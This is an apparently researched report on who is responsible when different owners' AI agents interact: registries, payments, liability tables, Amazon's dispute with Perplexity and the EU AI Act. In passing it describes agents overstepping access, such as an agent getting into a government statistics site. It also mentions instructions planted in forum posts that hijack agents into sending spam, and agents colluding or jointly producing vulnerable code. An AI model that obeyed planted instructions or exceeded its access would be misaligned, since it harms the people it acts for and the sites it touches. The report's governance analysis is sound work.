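| Layered safeguards (*Distributional AGI Safety*) | Market operators, agent developers and regulators | Access to other agents' skills in a safer market | Work with other agents on the open internet |
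| Divided powers (Baronchelli) | Platforms, public authorities and courts, each with a limited role | Somewhere to take a complaint | Ignore a ruling if nobody can find its owner |

### Whether the incentives are strong enough

Chan and colleagues give the clearest account of why an agent's owner would join. A website could make its agent channel faster and easier to use than its pages for people, and let agents make more requests there. Chan and colleagues consider the matter urgent because this incentive weakens as agents get better at using ordinary pages. An agent's identity is useless if no one else recognises it, but some of the other measures they propose don't depend on wide adoption. For example, a firm that builds a way to undo its own agent's mistakes benefits even if no other firm does.

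Certificates have sometimes been unreliable. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Research they cite found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. The seal was most useful to companies that had given customers reason to doubt them. A voluntary certificate for agents could attract similar companies unless someone checked the certifiers, and those checks would also need funding.

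Separate markets face a collective problem because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, no single actor controls how permeable the agent economy is. If one timber market holds every sale for a human check and another ships immediately, impatient buyers will use the second. The first market may then lose most of its trade without making the wider economy much safer. A government could require these checks in every market in its territory, but agents and their owners might then use a market abroad.

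Agents outside a scheme still need things from people inside it, most obviously money. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, argues that payments pass through a few institutions that can observe and block them. These institutions already do this to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. Their enforcement need not be perfect to be useful, since a fraudulent selling agent that can't receive card payments will find fewer victims.

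Payment controls have two important gaps. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents that run on blockchain networks and other decentralised systems, hold their own digital assets and can keep operating without any single authority's permission. Banks can't freeze these assets because they don't hold them. Such an agent would still have trouble buying oak from a mill that accepts only dollars, so this gap matters most for purely digital goods. The second gap is that many attacks require no payment. Planting instructions on Moltbook cost almost nothing, and blocking a bank account would not have removed the posts.

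### Central registries and their gatekeepers

The main dispute about open networks is whether agents should have to register with a central body. Chan and colleagues compare linking agents to legal identities to putting licence plates on cars. A plate doesn't display the driver's name, but it gives someone hit by the car a way to find the driver. A registry would also let a site count people instead of agents. If one person ran 500 agents on Moltbook and 400 others ran one each, that person could outvote the other 400 combined. With a reliable registry, the site could give each person a single vote.

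An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology objects that agents would then depend on a few gatekeepers to operate, and it favours credentials that an agent can carry from one service to another. For example, a company that sells agents could run the registry and be slow to approve a competitor's, or a government could refuse to register its critics' agents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that losing anonymity can also discourage whistleblowers and endanger people's safety. A central registry would also attract attackers. The Moltbook forum showed how much damage a single exposed key can do, and a breach of a registry covering every agent in a country could do more.

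Voluntary schemes avoid much of this, but they leave out those who most need rules, because a fraudster has no reason to join. Members can respond by refusing to deal with outsiders, but this works only if there are enough members. If 90 of 100 mills require identification, an anonymous buyer can still go to the other ten, which may charge less because they don't pay for checks. Tech Policy Press describes the existing mixture of AI governance initiatives as both polycentric and weak, because it has no defined centre or hierarchy.

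Registration would also have been of limited help on Moltbook, because an attacker who plants an instruction in a post acts through somebody else's agent. If the furniture maker's agent read such a post and sent spam to every mill in the country, a registry would identify the furniture maker, who was also a victim. Investigators would still have to trace the post to the attacker, who might have used a stolen token. A registry is more useful against people who openly run too many agents than against those who hijack other people's.

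Investigators may be able to trace some agents without registering them all. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing canaries, which are distinctive pieces of text, where the agent will read them. The company that provides the agent can then search its own records for the canary and identify the account, so owners don't have to reveal themselves to everyone in advance. Detection was near-perfect with simple canaries based on particular words when the owner wasn't trying to hide. Canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing, and filtering them out made the agent worse at its task. But the method needs a provider that keeps records and is willing to search them, so it would help little against someone running a downloaded model at home.

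The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because registration can be combined with portable credentials. Several competing organisations, rather than a single registry, could issue identities, keep owners' names confidential and let an agent take its record elsewhere. Websites could require an identifiable owner only for large orders or irreversible actions. This would protect most harmless uses of anonymity while making expensive frauds harder.

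Someone would still have to decide which issuers to accept. Encrypted websites rely on a similar arrangement, in which many organisations issue certificates but a few browser makers decide which issuers to trust. That gives browser makers considerable power, though users who dislike their decisions can change browsers. If an agent's issuer lost recognition, the agent's owner would need a comparable alternative and a way to appeal.

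## How responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and platforms

A registry or signed credential can show whose agent placed a bad order, but the owner may not be the one who should bear the loss, because the agent's developer, the seller or the marketplace may have been better able to prevent it.

### Preventing, explaining and paying

Responsibility for a harm can mean a duty to prevent it, to explain it or to pay for it. These duties often fall on different parties. If a haulier's lorry crashes because its brakes were worn, the haulier should have replaced the brakes and has to explain why it didn't, but its insurer pays for the damage despite not having caused the crash.

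The party that can explain a harm involving an AI agent may not be the one that could most easily have prevented it. When an OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare statistics website, OpenAI had the only records of what the agent had done, but the weakness was in a site that only Services Australia could fix.

People who argue about responsibility sometimes have different duties in mind. A firm may say that it couldn't have predicted its agent's mistake, a customer may reply that somebody has to cover the loss, and both could be right.

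A firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, but also a reason to disclose as little as possible about them. Firms that connect their agents could therefore agree that a firm that reports a mistake within a day pays a smaller share of the loss.

### Four principles that can disagree

There are four common principles for deciding who should have these duties. They assign the duties to the party that controlled the agent or its surroundings, the one that knew about the danger, the one that benefits from the activity, or the one that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

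In simple cases, control, knowledge, benefit and the ability to prevent the loss most cheaply all point to the same party, but they can also point to different ones. Suppose a furniture maker's buying agent pays $4,500 on a timber exchange for oak boards that don't exist, and the fraudulent seller disappears. The furniture maker had control, since it could have told its agent to buy only from mills it knew. The exchange had the knowledge, because two other buyers had complained about the seller that morning. The agent's developer benefits most directly, as it takes 2 percent of everything the agent spends, while the exchange charges a flat annual fee. The payment company could have prevented the loss most cheaply by holding new sellers' money until the goods arrived.

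Each principle has a weakness if used alone. A rule based on control lets a developer avoid responsibility by handing its customers settings they don't understand. A rule based on knowledge rewards an exchange that stops reading complaints, unless it also covers what the exchange should have known. Benefits are hard to compare, since the furniture maker also saves staff time by using the agent. The lowest-cost principle needs figures the parties may not have, and it can put the burden on a victim who could have taken a cheap precaution.

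The principles conflict less when the duties to pay for a loss, explain it and prevent another are considered separately. In the fraud case, the exchange should probably pay most of the $4,500, because it had been warned and could have suspended the seller in a minute. It should also explain why it didn't. The payment company had no warning, so there is less reason to make it pay for this loss, but it should start holding new sellers' money.

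### Singapore's division of responsibility

Under version 1.5 of Singapore's IMDA framework, published in May 2026, the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. The framework's map of the supply chain includes model developers, platform providers, system providers or app developers, providers of tools such as MCP servers, deployers and end users. One organisation can have several roles; for example, a firm that builds an agent and then uses it is both a system provider and a deployer.

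Listing platform providers separately from system providers makes sense because the two can prevent different mistakes. If one company hosts an agent and another writes its instructions, the host can keep the logs safe but may not know that the instructions leave out a spending limit. IMDA's map names these parties but doesn't list each one's duties.

The detailed duties apply to teams inside the deployer. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can reach. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and teach people how to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly test them by simulating attacks. Users attend training, follow the rules and report problems.

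IMDA illustrates this with a system of three agents that PwC Singapore built to draft research sections for internal reports. The owner of each use case remains accountable for using the system responsibly. A risk team advises on controls, and the people who use a draft must check it first. The AI Factory, the unit that built the system, also watches for changes in the underlying model. This is a good arrangement because someone who asks for a draft report is unlikely to notice when a vendor updates the model. But everyone involved works for PwC, so a senior manager can settle any dispute about who should have done what.

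Separate companies need a contract to divide responsibility between them. IMDA advises deployers to agree with their suppliers on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps. It also recommends asking suppliers what their agents can do, how the agents handle data and whether they log tool use. If the answers are poor, the deployer can choose another supplier, build its own agent or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

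Making the deployer accountable gives an injured party someone to approach. But a furniture maker with 40 employees can't renegotiate a large vendor's terms, so its only option may be to use the agent for fewer tasks. IMDA's map of responsibilities also leaves out the counterparty and any marketplace where agents with different owners interact, both of which matter a great deal when two agents make a bad deal.

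### Duties by actor

The following table is one reasonable way to fill these gaps. "Platform" here means the operator of the place where the agents meet.

| Actor | Duty to prevent | Duty to explain | When it should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test for likely failures and warn customers about known faults and about updates | Say what it tested and what it knew | It knew about a serious fault and did not warn customers |
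| Agent developer | Build in checks on spending, quantities and permissions, and a way to stop the agent | Give customers logs they can understand | It left out a check that a competent developer would have included |
| Deployer | Choose suitable tasks, set limits and name someone who can step in | Tell the injured party what its agent did | It pays outsiders first, then recovers money from others at fault |
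| Platform | Make listings and orders clear, hold unusual orders and act on complaints | Supply its record of what passed between the agents | Its design, its rules or its failure to act contributed to the loss |
| User | Give clear instructions and read warnings | Say honestly what they asked for | Rarely, if they are an employee; more often, if they are also the deployer |

The deployer pays outsiders first because it chose to use the agent and knows which companies supplied it. A seller shouldn't have to work out whether a language model or the software around it caused a mistake before it can get its money back. The deployer can dispute the cause with its suppliers afterwards.

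This works less well for consumers who deploy their own agents, because they may not be able to afford a large loss. The agent's developer should therefore do more to prevent losses, for example by setting a low spending limit that applies unless the consumer chooses to raise it.

### Forty laptops instead of four

Suppose the furniture maker needs four laptops, which cost $1,000 each. Its shopping agent finds them on an online marketplace, but 40 arrive because the seller's agent took less than a second to accept an order for 40. The seller agrees to take back the extra 36 if the furniture maker covers the seller's costs. The seller can resell them only as returned goods, for $150 less each, or $5,400 in total. Extra shipping costs another $600, so the total loss is $6,000.

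The fair division of responsibility depends on why 40 laptops arrived. In each case below, the furniture maker had also failed to set a spending limit, although the agent's software had a setting for one.

| Cause | Furniture maker | Agent developer | Seller | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error: the manager asked for 4 and the agent ordered 40 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Vague instruction: the manager asked for "laptops for the team", and the agent counted all 40 staff | $5,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
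| Unclear listing: the agent ordered 4, but the listing showed the price of one laptop and sold boxes of ten | $1,000 | $0 | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| Ignored warning: the agent ordered 40 by mistake, and the manager confirmed the order without reading the marketplace's warning | $5,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Another arbitrator might choose different amounts, but the reasons for moving the loss from one party to another are fairly clear.

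With the model error, the agent developer pays most because it could have prevented the mistake cheaply. If the agent makes this error once in 10,000 orders, the average loss is 60 cents per order. Ordinary code that compares the quantity in the order with the quantity in the instruction might cost 1 cent per order and catch nine errors in ten, which would save 54 cents. Having an employee check every order might cost $2 each time, more than the average loss. The furniture maker still pays a third because it could have set a spending limit once and left it in place.

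The model developer pays nothing here, even though its model made the mistake, because it sells a general-purpose model and warns customers that the model sometimes gets numbers wrong. The developer also has no way to check each laptop order. If it had known that its latest update often changed quantities and had told nobody, it should pay much of the agent developer's $4,000.

A check on quantities wouldn't help with the vague instruction, because there is no number to compare. The agent could have asked how many people needed a laptop, so its developer pays a share. But an agent that asks about every small ambiguity isn't much use, and the manager could have made the instruction clear by adding one word.

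In the case of the unclear listing, the agent did what the manager asked. The seller wrote the misleading listing, and the marketplace designed a form with no field for the number of items in a box. If other buyers had already complained about the same problem, the marketplace should pay more.

The loss shifts to the furniture maker because a person there ignored the warning and could have stopped the order. If the marketplace had asked only the shopping agent instead of a person, and the agent had confirmed its own mistake, the agent developer and the marketplace should share most of the loss. If the seller's agent had received the warning and accepted the order anyway, the seller should pay more. Without a warning, the seller had no reason to object, since companies often buy 40 laptops.

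### Card payments and suppliers' terms

If the furniture maker paid by card, it could ask its bank to reverse the payment. Card networks allow these reversals, called chargebacks, for reasons such as fraud or goods that never arrived. Those reasons do not fit an agent's mistake well, because the furniture maker gave the agent permission to use the card and, in most of these cases, the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

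Better payment records, such as Mastercard Agent Pay records or a signed AP2 mandate, would help with some of these disputes. If the mandate allowed at most four laptops, the companies that checked it should have rejected the order. If it allowed any number of laptops up to a total of $50,000, it would support the seller's case.

The agent developer's contract terms may matter more than its fault. Software companies often limit what they have to pay a customer, for example to the fees the customer paid in the past year. If the furniture maker pays $50 a month under such a contract, it can recover at most $600 of the developer's $4,000 share and has to cover the other $3,400 itself.

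Such limits on liability can be reasonable. Without one, a developer that earns $600 a year from a customer could face a claim for a million dollars, and it would have to charge every customer more. A fairer contract might keep the low limit for unusual failures and set a higher one for mistakes that a standard check would have caught.

### When the platform is also a competitor

A marketplace can use its terms to forbid purchases by outside agents, as Amazon has done. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, shows that a platform's safety reasons can be hard to separate from its commercial ones.

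Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon.

According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court granted an injunction against the Assistant. According to an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, the court reasoned that a user's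 consent was different from Amazon's authorisation, and that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It held that under US anti-hacking law the Assistant is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. It added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

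The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and their reasoning depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's directly. They also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray point to an earlier case in which LinkedIn lost on the anti-hacking law but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that its opponent had broken its user agreement.

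Amazon has also turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on the evening of 20 September. Muse's users saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

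The appeals court decided who accesses a website, not who should pay if the Assistant orders 40 laptops. Perplexity's servers choose the Assistant's next steps, so Perplexity has a good deal of control over what it buys. Calling the agent a tool doesn't remove that control, and toolmakers can be responsible for faults in their products.

Amazon has both security and commercial reasons for objecting to Muse. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, both of which would worry any shop. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords and that users' details go into secure storage. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which may help shoppers but also help Amazon decide what they see. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's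 Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity has an interest in saying so, but an agent that ignores advertisements would cost Amazon money.

Amazon compares itself to a restaurant that can refuse to work with a delivery app. That comparison is fair for goods that Amazon sells itself. It is weaker for goods sold by independent sellers on its marketplace, because Amazon's ban also stops them from receiving orders from Muse, which some of them might welcome.

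One way to judge such a rule is to ask whether the platform applies it to its own agents, and whether a milder rule would deal with the risk. Amazon could require a safer way to log in if the problem is stolen passwords, or a label if the problem is hidden agents. A total ban is harder to justify on safety grounds, although it is simpler to enforce. Labelling an agent would also have to bring its developer some benefit, and Perplexity had little reason to identify the Assistant when Amazon had already said it would not be allowed in.

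Whether a platform invites or bans agents should affect what it owes when something goes wrong. A marketplace that invites agents and earns money from their orders should check for obvious mistakes and pay when its checks fail. A marketplace that bans agents has a better case for leaving the loss with the user who broke its terms and the developer who encouraged it. But it still has to deal with its own sellers, who may have shipped a mistaken order, such as one for 40 laptops, in good faith.

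### Harm with no decisive contributor

In the laptop cases, someone could have prevented the loss by acting differently, but sometimes nobody could have done so alone. Suppose a small mill's website allows each visitor 60 requests a minute and fails if it receives more than 1,000 a minute in total. One morning, 20 firms' agents each send 60 requests a minute to check the price of oak. The site fails under the combined 1,200 requests a minute, and the mill loses $20,000 in profit before it can repair the site.

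Every agent kept to the limit. Each owner can also truthfully say that the site would have failed even without its agent, because the other 19 would have sent 1,140 requests. If the mill has to show that the site would have stayed up without a particular agent, it gets no compensation.

Under a more suitable legal test for such cases, something contributed to the harm if it was a necessary part of a group of causes that was enough to produce it. Seventeen of these agents would have been enough, because they send 1,020 requests. Without one of the 17, the total falls to 960 and the site stays up. Each of the 20 agents belongs to some group of 17, so all of them contributed. An equal division would cost each owner $1,000.

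Under joint liability, the mill could demand the whole $20,000 from any one owner, who would then have to recover the other owners' shares from them. This protects the mill if some owners are bankrupt or can't be found. If five are missing, the remaining 15 pay about $1,333 each. But the mill will pursue the richest owner it can identify. On an open network, that gives firms a reason to hide who owns their agents, which would make the other problems harder to solve.

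A compulsory fund would compensate businesses without anyone having to find the owners of the agents that caused the loss. If failures of this kind cost small businesses $2 million a year and agents make 100 million purchases a year, a levy of 2 cents per purchase would cover the losses, excluding the cost of running the fund. The mill would only have to show that agents overloaded its site and how much it lost. But careful owners would pay as much per purchase as careless ones, and the owner of an agent that checks prices all day without buying anything would pay nothing. A levy on requests would be fairer but harder to collect.

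If insurance were compulsory, insurers could charge careless owners more. But they would need records of past losses to set prices, and planned interactions between different firms' agents are still too rare to provide many.

Another possibility is to treat the group of agents as a single responsible body, much as the law treats a company. In *Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List argues that companies and states can be agents in their own right, and that companies are a useful precedent for AI. A company can be required to pay compensation for harm even if nobody can trace the harm to a particular employee. This fills what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can properly be held responsible.

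List doesn't think every group qualifies as an agent. A group must have some representation of its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public square doesn't meet these conditions. The 20 agents at the mill's website don't either, since they have no common goal and may not know about one another.

Treating a group of agents as one body makes better sense when they share a plan and a memory. But such a group usually belongs to one company, which can already be made to pay, so it seems to need this treatment least. The approach could be useful for a group that several firms set up together, if they also gave it money to pay claims.

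If the law recognised groups of agents, it would need to require them to hold assets. Otherwise, owners could use a group with no assets to avoid paying for the harm their agents caused. List points out that a court can punish a company by taking its assets, and asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

A fund is probably the best of these options for the mill, because the losses are modest and many parties contributed to them, none of whom did much wrong. Joint liability works better when a few firms knowingly connect their agents for a common project, because they can choose their partners and agree in advance how to share a loss.

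### A proof that responsibility can run out

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) go further in *The Accountability Horizon* and argue that in some systems responsibility cannot be divided fairly among individuals. They prove this in a mathematical model where people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a doctor reviews an agent's treatment advice, and the doctor's decision then changes what a diagnostic agent recommends.

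They require a division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome can bear any responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome beforehand, knowing what they knew and did.
3. At least one party has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 100 percent.

The proof also needs a measure of autonomy, which Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often an agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.72. The score for the whole system, Λ, is the lowest autonomy score of any AI agent in such a loop.

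In the model, some outcomes depend only on how the members of the loop respond to one another, and no member can foresee them with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is autonomy. If autonomy is 0.72, each member can bear at most 28 percent of the responsibility. A loop of three, such as a purchasing manager, a buying agent and a selling agent, can therefore bear at most 84 percent. Nobody outside the loop affected the outcome, so at least 16 percent, or $960 of a $6,000 loss, cannot be assigned to anyone.

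In general, a loop of *n* members can together bear at most *n*(1 − Λ) of the responsibility, which is less than 100 percent whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The calculation assumes that the AI agents can bear some of the responsibility themselves. If only the purchasing manager could be responsible, 72 percent would be assigned to no one.

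Tibebu and Shemtaga give three examples with invented figures. A hospital system scores 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.67. A financial trading system scores 0.621, close to the same threshold. A system for drafting government policy has no loop, because officials review the agents' work and the agents don't react to the officials during the same decision. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, however autonomous its agents are. The researchers also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, and all of them behaved as the theorem predicts. They present this as a check that the model is consistent, not as evidence about systems in use.

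If the assumptions hold, more audits won't close the gap. An audit can change how responsibility is divided, but not what anyone could have foreseen. Making an agent's beliefs more visible to its supervisor can help, but in the model it does so by reducing the agent's autonomy.

The condition about foresight is the hardest to accept. Suppose a lorry driver speeds, taking a 1 in 100 risk of a crash, and then crashes. The condition limits the driver's responsibility to 1 percent, even though no AI is involved and nobody else did anything wrong. Courts and insurers would instead ask whether the driver should have avoided the risk, even if a crash was unlikely. To show that responsibility can be fully divided below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the contributors' foresight adds up to at least 100 percent, which often won't be true of rare accidents.

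Real institutions also consider parties that may take no part in the agents' exchanges, such as a deployer that set no spending limit, a developer that left out a check or a marketplace that designed a confusing form. Their decisions shaped the system before the agents started, and they are often the best parties to hold responsible. They would have no responsibility in the model, because there they would have no effect on the outcome.

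Other, more technical assumptions are that the connections between members stay fixed and that members' reactions to one another settle into a single stable result. These could hold for a controlled system inside a bank, but they poorly describe an open network where agents come and go, or a price spiral that never settles.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the theorem no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the harm, and they mention joint liability as a precedent for sharing responsibility. Employers already pay for staff mistakes that no manager could have foreseen, and insurers pay for accidents they didn't cause. So the theorem doesn't show that the mill or the furniture maker must go without compensation.

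Foresight matters especially when assigning blame. A firm might name one employee as accountable for two agents that exchange hundreds of offers a minute, then dismiss that employee when something goes wrong. If the employee could neither predict the agents' behaviour nor stop it in time, the dismissal will not make anyone more careful. The firm would do better to bear the loss itself and slow the agents down enough for the employee to intervene.

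## What existing law requires

Legislators have written very little law specifically for interactions between AI agents with different owners, but several older laws apply to these agents. In a dispute over who pays for 36 unwanted laptops, an arbitrator can consider what would be fair, while a court has to determine which law applies, whom it binds and whether it was in force at the time.

| Body of law | Whom it binds | Does it reach dealings between different owners' agents? | Position in early December 2026 |
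|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers and deployers of AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models | Partly, and mostly one system at a time | Rules on models and disclosure apply; high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| EU product liability | Manufacturers, and some importers, sellers and platforms | Yes, if a defective product injures a person or damages private property | New rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
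| Contract law | The parties to a deal | Yes, but it does little for anyone else | In force |
| Competition law | Firms that agree or coordinate | Yes, if there is an agreement; rarely, if the agents only react to each other | In force |
| Data protection law | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and those that handle it for them | Yes, but only for personal data | In force |

### Providers, deployers and the supply chain

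The EU AI Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider, usually the agent developer, develops an AI system or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its professional work, as the furniture maker does. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats agents as covered by the Act's existing definitions, not as a separate category, though the Commission calls its thinking on them preliminary.

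The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses in eight areas, such as employment, credit and law enforcement. The provider must manage foreseeable risks, document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs for at least six months.

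The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include buying oak, so ten buying agents could buy all the oak on an exchange without any of their owners having the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Paying car insurance claims isn't on the list either, because the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also exclude systems that assess only companies' creditworthiness.

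A vendor can still acquire these duties by advertising an agent as suitable for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft, such an agent counts as high-risk unless the vendor consistently rules out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

Under Article 25 of the Act, which deals with supply chains, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The furniture maker could become the provider of a high-risk system if it told its general office agent to rank job applicants.

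*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote part of this article in July. The original vendor must give the new provider technical documentation, warn it about known failures and let it test the system. But the vendor has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The furniture maker could then have all the duties of a provider without any right to the vendor's help.

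The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. Free, open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The Omnibus makes breaches of these duties punishable by fines.

Article 25 covers companies whose products go into one another's systems. When the insurer's agent negotiates with the repair firm's agent, neither firm has built the other's agent into its own system, so the article probably doesn't require them to tell each other anything about how their agents work. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify this.

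### The revised timetable

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the chapter on general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European Commission (2026) gives August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers.

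| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market in August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start will be exempt from most of them unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

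The exemption is hard to apply to agents, whose vendors often replace the model or add tools. In June, the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels think tank. An agent's behaviour can also change without an update, for example when it stores memories of past dealings. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

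### When two firms' agents count as one system

Suppose a bank's agent decides whether to lend to a customer, and first asks a budgeting company's agent how reliably the customer pays bills. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, but the budgeting company's agent might avoid the high-risk rules if the two agents don't form one AI system.

Under the Commission's draft, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft extends this to agents that interact through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. This would stop a vendor from avoiding the rules by splitting one credit-scoring system into five agents that each look harmless.

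The test works well if the bank buys both agents from one vendor as a package for loan decisions. It also seems to work if the budgeting company offers its agent to banks for loan decisions. The two agents would then probably count as one system, although the draft's passage on combined systems doesn't settle which company is the provider of the whole system. If the bank combined the agents and runs the system under its own name, the bank seems the most likely provider.

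The answer is less clear if the budgeting company built its agent only to help customers plan their spending, and the bank's agent just queries it. The two agents' joint outputs influence the loan, which suggests they are one system. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider intended, and the budgeting company never intended its agent to help with loans. It is therefore more likely that only the bank's agent is high-risk. The customer still has some protection, because the bank has to manage the risks of its own system, including its reliance on outside information.

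In other cases, neither agent may be high-risk. For example, an employer's scheduling agent might offer interview times, and a job site's agent might pass them to applicants and give each slot to whoever answers first. Applicants who are at work all day would never get an interview. The two agents would in effect select candidates by reply speed, although each provider intended only to arrange appointments. The draft lets purely procedural functions stay outside the high-risk rules if they are separable and don't materially influence a decision. A regulator could argue that these two agents do materially influence a decision, but it would first have to discover that they were working together.

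In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren identifies this gap in the draft, which covers agents that jointly serve one high-risk purpose but not the risks that arise when separately controlled agents interact without such a purpose. Nugteren thinks the Commission should seriously consider classifying highly autonomous systems as high-risk whatever their purpose, taking into account which tools the agent can use. That would cover more agents, but autonomy is a poor measure of this problem, because the scheduling agents could exclude the same applicants even if they followed a simple script.

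The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

### Tests, disclosure and incident reports

Providers of the general-purpose models that most agents run on have their own duties, and those whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce it. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards classifying it as posing systemic risk. Nugteren points out that the EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies to evaluate. The code is one of the few places where EU rules already in operation mention how agents interact with one another.

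Testing models separately can miss what they do together. Nugteren cites research in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43 percent of cases when combined and under 3 percent when used separately. That study was about attackers who deliberately combine models, and both models are now old, so it doesn't show how often ordinary agents go wrong together.

Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to analyse how their systems interact with others as part of their monitoring. Each provider will do this from its own records. Nugteren found no mechanism for providers to share their findings when a problem spans several systems.

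Incident reports may also go to different authorities. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and receives reports of serious incidents involving the high-risk ones. National authorities supervise most other systems. If an agent from a large AI company and an agent from a small software firm caused harm together, each authority could receive a report covering only one agent's part in the incident. The AI Office must forward what it learns to the authority in the provider's home country, but the other report may be with a different authority.

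Even complete records may not show which agent was at fault. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5 percent of cases and the exact step in 14.2 percent. Newer models may well do better, but human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of them.

According to DLA Piper, the Act's disclosure rule requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidance from May extended this to agents that are merely likely to interact with a person. But the rule doesn't help a car insurer whose AI service agent deals with a customer's undisclosed AI agent, because the insurer's side of the conversation is software too.

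### Injuries and private property

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. The maker of a defective agent can therefore be liable to an injured person even if the maker was careful. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

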